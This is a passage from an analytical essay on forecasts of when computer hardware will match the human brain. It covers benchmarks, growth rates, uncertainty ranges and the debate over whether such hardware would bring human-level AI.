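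Dettmers would object that a peak figure doesn't show whether memory and connections can keep the arithmetic units supplied. The owners of the two sites haven't published benchmark scores, but SoftBank has published scores for CHIE-4, a Japanese machine built from Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Its listed core count corresponds to about 4,100 B200s. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per B200, the larger AI site equals about 467,000 B200s, or 114 CHIE-4s, so the table multiplies CHIE-4's scores by 114. HPL-MxP, the benchmark in the table's second row, solves the same kind of problem as HPL but does much of the work with lower-precision numbers.

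| Measure | CHIE-4 (FLOP/s) | Larger AI site, estimated (FLOP/s) | Share of Dettmers's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit peak | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 200% |
| HPL-MxP | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 35% |
| HPL | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.4% |
| HPCG | 3.8 × 10^15 | 4.3 × 10^17 | 0.04% |

These estimates assume that performance grows in proportion to the number of chips. A site this large would lose some performance to communication between chips, and its owner may not be able to run the whole site as one machine. The top and bottom rows still differ by a factor of about 5,000 for the same hardware, which is more than the gap between most published estimates of what a brain needs.

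Dettmers's method uses the bottom row, where the AI site is 11.3 doublings short of his threshold. At 2.3 years per doubling, hardware would reach the threshold in about 2052. That is ten years earlier than the date counted from LineShine, because the AI site would have about 20 times LineShine's HPCG score if it scaled perfectly. His forecast is for the fastest machine in the world, so the AI site may be the fairer baseline.

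However, HPCG is a poor match for a program that reuses data as heavily as his. The HPL-MxP row seems the best guide because it reflects measured performance on lower-precision numbers. By that measure, the site has about a third of the arithmetic performance it needs, a gap of only one and a half doublings.

On the assumptions used earlier, the program needs 8.6 × 10^17 bytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 467,000 B200s have more than four times that. The connections between chips are a bigger problem. If every neuron messaged all its targets at each of the 200 steps per second, each chip would have to handle about 1.8 terabytes per second. A B200's fast links can just about carry that, but only within a rack of 72 GPUs. CHIE-4 connects its computers with 400-gigabit links, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second. With one such link per chip, the network would be more than 30 times too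 slow.

Dettmers's suspicion that the network would become the bottleneck therefore looks right for the program he describes, at least if its neurons are scattered at random. If neurons sent messages only when they fired, at one spike a second, the traffic would fall 200-fold to about 9 gigabytes per second per chip, well within what the link can carry. The chips would still have to complete each exchange within five milliseconds, and nobody has tried this with hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

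Even the site's estimated HPCG score is more than twice what the program would need on Byrnes's corrected count. So the largest AI data centres are probably close to Dettmers's threshold in arithmetic if his formula is right, and already past Byrnes's lower threshold in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth if Byrnes is right. In either case, only the need for better connections between chips could justify a forecast as late as 2078.

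## How uncertain are the dates?

Dettmers (2015) estimated that hardware would match a brain in 2037, 2053 or 2078, depending only on the assumed growth rate. He used the same threshold for all three dates, although it is probably the least certain number in the calculation.

### What an error costs in years

If the threshold is ten times too low, the forecast date is 6 years too early with a doubling time of 1.8 years, and 10 years too early with a doubling time of three years. An error in the doubling time matters more when the gap is larger. Adding a tenth of a year to the doubling time delays the date by 2.1 years if the gap is 21 doublings, but by less than four months if it is three doublings.

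But the disagreement over the threshold is much more than tenfold. Byrnes's corrections to Dettmers's formula lower the threshold by a factor of about 50,000, to 2.15 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Hardware then needs 15.6 fewer doublings to reach it, which moves the date 28 years earlier, from 2053 to 2025, if each doubling takes 1.8 years, and 47 years earlier, from 2078 to 2031, if each takes three. Either shift is larger than the 25 years between 2053 and 2078. Byrnes was not offering his own estimate, so the new dates show only how much the forecast depends on the threshold.

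The choice of baseline can shift the dates almost as much. For the largest AI data centre, the 8-bit peak is about 5,000 times the estimated HPCG score. That gap is 12.3 doublings, or 22 to 37 years at the same two rates.

The table below starts from LineShine's scores of 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG and 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The growth rates are Dettmers's two slower ones and those observed since his baseline.

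| Threshold (FLOP/s) | HPCG, 1.8 years per doubling | HPCG, 2.3 years | HPCG, 3 years | HPL, 2.2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 or 10^16 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 10^17 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | Passed |
| 10^18 | 2036 | 2039 | 2043 | Passed |
| 10^19 | 2042 | 2047 | 2053 | 2031 |
| 1.075 × 10^21 | 2054 | 2062 | 2073 | 2046 |
| 10^22 | 2060 | 2070 | 2083 | 2053 |
| 10^25 | 2078 | 2093 | 2113 | 2075 |

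If HPCG performance doubles every 2.3 years, the HPCG date could already have passed or could be as late as 2093, depending on the threshold. Changing the growth rate shifts the date by only three years for a threshold of 10^17, but by 35 years for a threshold of 10^25.

The year 2053 appears twice in the table, once for 10^19 FLOP/s if HPCG scores double every three years and once for 10^22 FLOP/s with no allowance for bandwidth. A forecast of 2053 could therefore rest on either set of assumptions.

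### Probabilities instead of a date

In December 2017, AI Impacts estimated when hardware would match a brain at the cost of a human worker, and gave probabilities for different periods instead of a year. Its formula was T = log_R(H/C), with a range for each input:

- H, the performance per dollar needed, was 4 × 10^9 to 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. This is a brain of 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s divided by $2.6 million.
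- C, the performance per dollar of cheap hardware in 2017, was 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
- R, the yearly improvement, was 1.16 to 1.78. The low figure corresponds to prices that fall tenfold in 16 years and the high one to prices that fall tenfold in four.

The extreme values give

log_1.16(4 × 10^9 ÷ (3 × 10^10)) = −14 years to log_1.16(1.3 × 10^11 ÷ (3 × 10^8)) = 41 years,

or 2003 to 2058. Both ends use the slow growth rate. If hardware has already passed the threshold by some factor, slow growth means that it did so longer ago. At the fast rate, the same values of H and C give a range of only 2014 to 2028.

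AI Impacts warns against reading much into the width of this range, because it combined several rough intervals and the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. When it repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input, the range shrank to between −14 and 22 years. With a much wider set of estimates for the brain, it grew to between −31 and 99 years, or 1986 to 2116. AI Impacts gave the narrower estimates 60% of the weight and the wider ones 40%. It then estimated, without confidence, a 30% chance that hardware had already matched a brain at human cost, a 45% chance that it would do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

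This calculation uses the brain figure that AI Impacts converted from TEPS, so communication affects the threshold, while C and R measure only arithmetic. The conversion also makes the brain figure depend on computer design. Using Fugaku's ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS would raise the threshold about fourfold and delay the date by 2.4 to 9.3 years.

Whether hardware has met this standard depends on the unit. A B200 performs about 4.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and costs $30,000 to $40,000, so it provides 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^11 operations per second per dollar. That is close to the top of the range for H, so bare chips have nearly met even the most demanding version of the standard. In TEPS, the unit the threshold came from, matching a brain still costs at least $250 an hour on H100s, above the $100 target.

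The hardware needed to match a brain looks much more certain when measured in TEPS than in FLOP/s. AI Impacts' 2015 price estimates for brain-equivalent hardware span a factor of 35 based on TEPS and 3 × 10^11 based on FLOP/s. If prices fall tenfold every four years, these ranges correspond to 6 years and 46 years. But the TEPS range is narrow largely because it rests on a single method, counting the signals that cross synapses, and it doesn't account for the possibility that this is the wrong thing to count.

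### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, asked when someone could first scan a human brain and run it as a program. This requires a scanner, a computer, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, so his dates depend on more than hardware.

A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each with its own values for the following:

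- **Level of detail.** This centres on electrophysiology, which he and Bostrom had put at 10^22 FLOP/s, and typically varies by one level either way.
- **Budget.** The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every power of ten equally likely.
- **Computing power per dollar.** Each scenario uses a different random sample of historical data and fits an S-shaped curve to it, so growth eventually levels off.
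- **Scanning and neuroscience.** Serious research starts within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, and the time for neuroscience has a spread of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. The median date was 2064, half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

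These dates leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become good enough. If we count those, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, not 50%. The difference is larger for an alternative set of historical data that Sandberg tried. Its median is earlier, 2059, but that leaves out the 51% of scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. If we count those, the chance of emulation stays below 50% no matter how long we wait.

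The choice of curve matters even more. With a pure exponential, the median is 2115 and half of the dates fall between 2101 and 2129. The middle halves of the two sets of dates don't overlap. The exponential gives later dates, even though it never levels off, because it follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg says other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically, but this is hard to accept for the date, since the median moves by 51 years. He also warns readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses.

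Two of his assumptions now look doubtful. He capped the budget at $1 billion, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion by March 2025. He also modelled only processing, because he expected enough storage to arrive many years earlier, but Zanichelli and colleagues now count memory capacity among the main bottlenecks. A larger budget would make his dates earlier, and a shortage of memory would make them later.

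### How far does a trend wander?

Even when a trend continues, its pace varies. To measure how much this affects forecasts, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They chose dates in the past, extrapolated from the years before each one, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

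They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast is

K × √[(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)],

where K is the size of the yearly shocks, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it dominates when the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back.

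This suggests an error range for the rerun of Dettmers's forecast, which gave 2062. HPCG records cover 12 years, and the date is 36 years away. For DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, Farmer and Lafond found shocks of K = 0.38. If HPCG scores are equally noisy, the typical error is

0.38 × √[(11/9) × (36 + 108)] = 5.0

in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 150. That is 7.3 doublings, or 17 years at 2.3 years each. So the forecast would be 2062 give or take 17 years, even if the threshold and the baseline were exactly right. The real error is probably larger, because the HPCG record has grown in jumps. Farmer and Lafond also found that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to carry over into the next, which widens the range further.

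They tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, but Dettmers's dates, 2053 and 2078, were 38 and 63 years away when he wrote. They also left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, so their results may not apply to a technology that stalls.

Checking one extrapolation against another is of limited help. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on Wright's law, which relates cost to the total produced so far. When one method's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

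### When the trend changes

Storage prices show how abruptly a trend can change. AI Impacts reports that the price of secondary storage, such as disks, fell tenfold every 4.6 years over the long run but did not drop substantially between 2011 and 2015. Anyone who extrapolated the long-run trend in 2011 would have expected the price to fall by a factor of about seven by 2015.

A break like this can matter more than ordinary noise. If the HPCG record keeps doubling every 2.3 years until 2036 and then takes twice as long for each doubling, the date for reaching 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s moves from 2062 to 2088. If the record stopped growing in 2035, it would level off at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and never reach that threshold, a possibility that a forecast given as a year can't include.

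Changes in spending can also speed up or slow the trend. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost has grown 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing, performance would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months, and a thousandfold improvement would take 25 years instead of under eight.

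Budgets can't grow at this pace for long. If the trend continued until June 2030, the leading machine would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about 30 times what Colossus drew. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that companies may get around the power limit by spreading a training run over several sites. This would help little with running one mind, because links between distant sites are slower than links within a building.

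A new type of hardware could bring the dates forward. A chip that stored data beside its arithmetic units might close much of the gap between LineShine's HPL and HPCG scores in one step. Closing the whole gap would move the date 12 years earlier at 1.8 years per doubling, or 20 years earlier at three years per doubling.

### A wrong model of the brain

Trying a range of values for each input doesn't help if the formula is wrong. Dettmers estimates that a Purkinje cell, a very large neuron in the cerebellum, has 100,000 synapses, and says that 75,000 would be too conservative. Even if the lower figure cut his whole threshold by a quarter, the date would move by only about a year, while the choice of whether to multiply synapses by branches at all moves it by decades.

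The multiplication also makes his result depend heavily on a small number of cells. By his figures, the brain has about 100 million Purkinje cells, each with 1,000 dendrites and ten branches on each dendrite. Applying his method to them gives

10^8 × 200 × (100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) = 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s,

about half of his total for the whole brain, from roughly one neuron in 860. The same method gives less than a ten-thousandth of the total for the 50 billion granule cells, which make up most of the brain's neurons.

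Carlsmith lists several ways his own, much lower estimate could be wrong. Neurons might fire ten times a second on average, at least ten times the rate he assumed. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told him that computation in dendrites could conceivably multiply the computation needed for a simple neuron model by 10 to 100,000. At 2.3 years per doubling, hardware would take 8 to 38 years to grow by that much. LineShine's HPCG score would still be high enough if Carlsmith's best guess were raised tenfold, but not if it were raised a hundredfold.

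Carlsmith was surprised by how uncertain even basic facts about the brain are. Widely accepted numbers can be badly wrong for a long time. For example, scientists used to believe that the brain had ten glia (its non-neuronal cells) for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

### Errors that move together

The chance that a machine has enough arithmetic, memory and bandwidth by a given year depends on how closely progress in the three is linked. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being sufficient by 2050. The chance that all three are sufficient by then is 12.5% if they are independent, and 50% if either all of them are sufficient or none are.

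The resources probably improve partly together. A larger budget buys more of each, and a stall in chip manufacturing would hold them all back. But a designer who gives more of a chip's area or budget to arithmetic has less left for memory. Treating the resources as independent would probably make the combined date too late.

Sandberg raises a similar problem with his own model, in which energy efficiency is unrelated to computing power per dollar. In some of his scenarios, the first emulation needs more electricity than the world produced in 2010. He thinks very good hardware would probably also be very energy efficient, so the model may give too much weight to machines that are cheap to buy but use enormous amounts of power.

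The threshold and the baseline are also linked, because the low HPCG baseline suits Byrnes's low threshold better than Dettmers's high one. The 2062 date combines the high threshold with the low baseline, so it is less plausible than judging each input separately would suggest.

### How should a forecaster state a date?

Farmer and Lafond warn that single-number forecasts can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. The 2053 forecast looks precise to the year, but its inputs are uncertain by factors of thousands. Dettmers gave three dates, which is better than one, but their spread does not justify his statement that 2078 "might be quite accurate".

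A useful forecast would specify the machine or budget it covers, the program the threshold describes, the benchmark behind the baseline, and the growth rate with the years of data behind it. It would also include probabilities for different periods, including "already" and "never", and cover memory and connections between chips separately if they might reach the required level later than arithmetic.

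Carlsmith's probabilities for 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s allow a rough example. Combined with the table, they give the following forecast for the machine with the highest HPCG score:

*It is more likely than not that the machine can already do enough arithmetic for one brain, even when slow memory holds it back. If its score keeps doubling every 2.3 years, there is a less than 10% chance that this will take until after about 2062.*

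The forecast covers arithmetic only, and its range would need to be wider to allow for errors in the growth rate. But readers who disagree can see which assumption to change. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s would put a 50% chance on a date after 2062, using the same machine and growth rate.

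## Would matching hardware bring human-level AI?

People care about these dates mostly because they expect human-level AI to follow soon after the hardware. Kurzweil, for example, expected hardware to match a brain by 2020 and human-level AI by 2030, according to *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, the 2015 post in which Dettmers made his estimates.

Dettmers, by contrast, thinks hardware matching the brain is so far off that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress driven by AI, is unlikely this century. His forecast depends on brain-level hardware being necessary for human-level AI, whereas Kurzweil's depends on it being nearly sufficient, and either claim could be true without the other.

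### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec gave the fullest argument that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. His best evidence came from machine vision. At 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), programs could track a white line, at 10 MIPS they could guide a smart bomb, and at 100 MIPS they could keep a vehicle on a road.

AI disappointed nearly everyone between 1960 and 1990, even though computers became 100,000 times more powerful. Moravec replied to this objection that AI programs got none of the added power. As funding per researcher shrank, laboratories moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations, and a typical program had about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognize speech.

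Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought this supported his figure, since Kasparov might plausibly use his brain for chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so Deep Blue's win only weakly supports his figure.

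Many AI researchers of the time thought they already had enough hardware. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that colleagues found even his first estimate for the brain, 10^12 operations per second, "horribly pessimistic". In *Ripples and Puddles* he grants that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but calls it preposterous to think it sufficient for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

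In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned how far the vision and chess results generalize. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because the work needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew. The vision and chess results can't show that hardware also determines the rate of progress on those problems.

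Hanson also asked why, if hardware matters so much, we shouldn't fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer and computer power doubles every year. Each researcher would reach 10^8 MIPS, Moravec's threshold for matching a brain, in year 20. Ten researchers with far more expensive machines would reach it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that Moravec still needed to specify how many trials success would take and what each would cost.

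Earlier in the exchange, Moravec had called computer power the "pacing factor" under the circumstances of the time and granted that other bottlenecks would matter in extreme cases. This claim is easier to defend than his original one, but it no longer gives a date for human-level AI.

His reply to Hanson also gives an early example of the bandwidth problem. In 1992 he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a CM-2, a machine with 4,096 small processors, but communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

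### Hardware without the software

The fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's threshold by 2005, but human-level AI did not follow. This doesn't quite refute his forecast, because he expected such machines to be used for physics and cared about what researchers could afford. Hardware that met his $1,000 standard arrived in about 2023, early in the current AI boom.

That timing is less impressive than it looks, since nobody trained the leading models on $1,000 computers. Moravec foresaw that developers would train programs on large machines and copy the results to small ones, but he suggested that the large machines might be 1,000 times as powerful as the small ones. The largest AI data centre's peak 8-bit speed is about 20 million times his threshold, though a single training run may not use the whole data centre.

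Carlsmith warns that creating and training a system as capable as a brain is "a substantial further challenge", even for someone who already has the hardware to run it. He also notes that training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the computation needed for training therefore accounts for part of the difficulty of finding the right software, which a forecast about running a brain leaves out.

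Better software can also make up for weaker hardware, and better hardware for weaker software, as AI Impacts points out. If a program uses hardware a hundredth as efficiently as a brain does, it needs a machine 100 times as powerful as the threshold, which takes 6.6 more doublings, or about 13 years at two years each. If it uses hardware ten times as efficiently as a brain, it needs only a tenth of the threshold.

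AI Impacts reasons that if hardware progress mattered much more than software progress, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware. In 2017 it thought the hardware might well exist already, and took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence that software matters too. That evidence is stronger now, since the fastest machine passed Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s as long ago as 2008. Anyone who still thinks human-level AI depends almost entirely on hardware has to believe that it requires much more computation than Carlsmith's guess, or that only cheap machines count.

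### Is computation like electricity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available,
- how much researchers know about building minds,
- how much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge.

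Forecasters can extrapolate the supply of computing power from existing graphs, but not the amount that human-level AI requires. That amount should fall as knowledge grows, so the rising supply will eventually meet it, but nobody knows how fast it is falling.

He thinks the brain's FLOP/s don't help predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and computers use computation so differently. He compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this would be absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing their computation would look just as absurd if we understood that difference equally well.

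Yudkowsky is also confident that a program could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel. A computer that does 1,000 operations in sequence can imitate 1,000 slow units working side by side, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next. This seems a sound reason to expect a lower threshold, but it gives no estimate of how much lower.

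Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that AI has improved fairly steadily as programs used more computation, and that it began to succeed at vision and speech when that computation came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's. He said electrical power has no such record, but if it did, and no better measure were available, he would want a forecast based on power too. He also thinks scientists are more likely to match the brain's software efficiency than its energy efficiency.

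Karnofsky has the stronger argument on whether computation is relevant, since the amount of computation clearly helps to predict what an AI system can do. But Yudkowsky's list explains why we can't use the brain's FLOP/s to predict when human-level AI will arrive. A correlation between computation and performance doesn't show how much computation human-level performance will need.

### Cotra's date is for training

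Much of their disagreement was about a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a method known as "biological anchors". *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the debate, reports that she put the probability of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

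Cotra's median is only a year away from Dettmers's middle date of 2053, but they are forecasting different things. Dettmers estimates when the fastest machine could run one brain in real time, while Cotra estimates when some AI project could afford to *train* a transformative model. For several of her anchors, she uses the brain's FLOP/s to estimate how large the model should be, then estimates how much computation it would take to train. For another, she counts the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history.

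Training takes far more computation than running a brain for any ordinary length of time. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, developers used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, and Cotra's model had to cover a further twelve orders of magnitude. A machine that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s could do GPT-3's training in about three years:

10^23 ÷ 10^15 = 10^8 seconds.

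It would need three trillion years for 10^35 FLOP. Cotra therefore relied on bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms to close the gap.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. One reason was that she now used a lower threshold, since AI that could automate most AI research might be enough to set off the larger changes. The retrospective also finds that her original report underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but later measurements suggest about 200%. At that rate, the computation needed to train a given model halves in under eight months, rather than the 2.6 years her estimate implied.

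The retrospective says that forecasters had expected "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, that gives

12 ÷ log10(3.6) = 21.6 years, or 12 ÷ log10(10.7) = 11.7 years.

Counted from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. This calculation is much simpler than the real models, but its results are close to theirs. Tom Davidson's update of Cotra's model gave 2043, and John Crox got 2030 when he put the measured growth rates into it.

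Karnofsky defended Cotra's median of 2052 as a soft upper limit, because by the time an expensive method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky objected that the expensive method might never work at all, and suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. So far that suspicion looks wrong, since the retrospective finds that larger models have kept improving in mostly predictable ways. But Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was probably too late. Cotra's least accurate number was for the growth of researchers' knowledge, one of the two things he had said nobody could graph.

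### What it takes to run one model

Running one copy of a leading model takes far less hardware than training it. A dense language model does about two operations per weight for each token, so the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 needs 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, much faster than a person talks. Companies generally don't publish the size of their best models, so the last column below assumes one that uses a trillion weights for each token. Both columns assume two bytes per weight.

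| To write 100 tokens per second | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights (assumed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| B200s for arithmetic | Under 1% of one | 9% of one |
| Memory capacity (bytes) | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 |
| B200s for capacity | 1 | 11 |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| B200s for bandwidth | 2 | 25 |

Even the larger model needs a fifth of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and about a five-millionth of Dettmers's threshold. These figures leave out the working data for each conversation, which can add a lot to them when the conversation is long. But even if a single copy ran on a whole rack of 72 B200s, Dettmers's threshold would be about 3,400 times the rack's 8-bit peak of 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

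Bandwidth is by far the scarcest resource for a single copy, though companies avoid most of this cost by batching.

Some newer models do more computation before they answer, which improves their results. Each answer then takes longer or requires more copies of the model, but this doesn't change the overall comparison much. A hundred copies of the trillion-weight model working on one problem would use 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

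### What can such models do?

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to the retrospective, in early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was making progress on tasks that take hours, and was close to doing tasks that take a day. METR mostly measures software work, so its results are weaker evidence about other jobs.

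Some forecasters now base their estimates of required computation on these measurements of present systems instead of on the brain's FLOP/s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's results to estimate how much effective compute it will take to build an "Automated Coder". It defines this as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

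The success of these models is good evidence that many tasks people do with their brains need hardware far below the high thresholds. This evidence holds even if a programmer uses only part of the brain to write code. If that part were a tenth, Dettmers's figure would give it 10^20 FLOP/s, about 500,000 times what the trillion-weight model uses. Either the brain needs far less than 10^21 FLOP/s, or programs can do this work with far less computation than the brain does, and in both cases automating the work doesn't require 10^21 FLOP/s.

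Some human abilities may need more hardware than this. Scaling up from a language model to a whole brain repeats Moravec's retina method and has the same weakness, because the part that computers handle well may not be typical. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. We can infer little from success at programming about how much hardware it takes to control a body in an unfamiliar kitchen.

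Another gap is that people keep learning on the job, whereas the figures in the table are for models whose weights stay fixed while they run. A model that updated its weights as it worked would need more computation and be harder to batch. These models also don't help someone who wants to copy a particular brain, since that still requires whatever detail the copy has to include.

Dettmers's argument against human-level AI this century therefore depends both on a high estimate for the brain and on human-level AI needing some ability that takes about 10^21 FLOP/s on any hardware, with any program, but nobody has identified such an ability.
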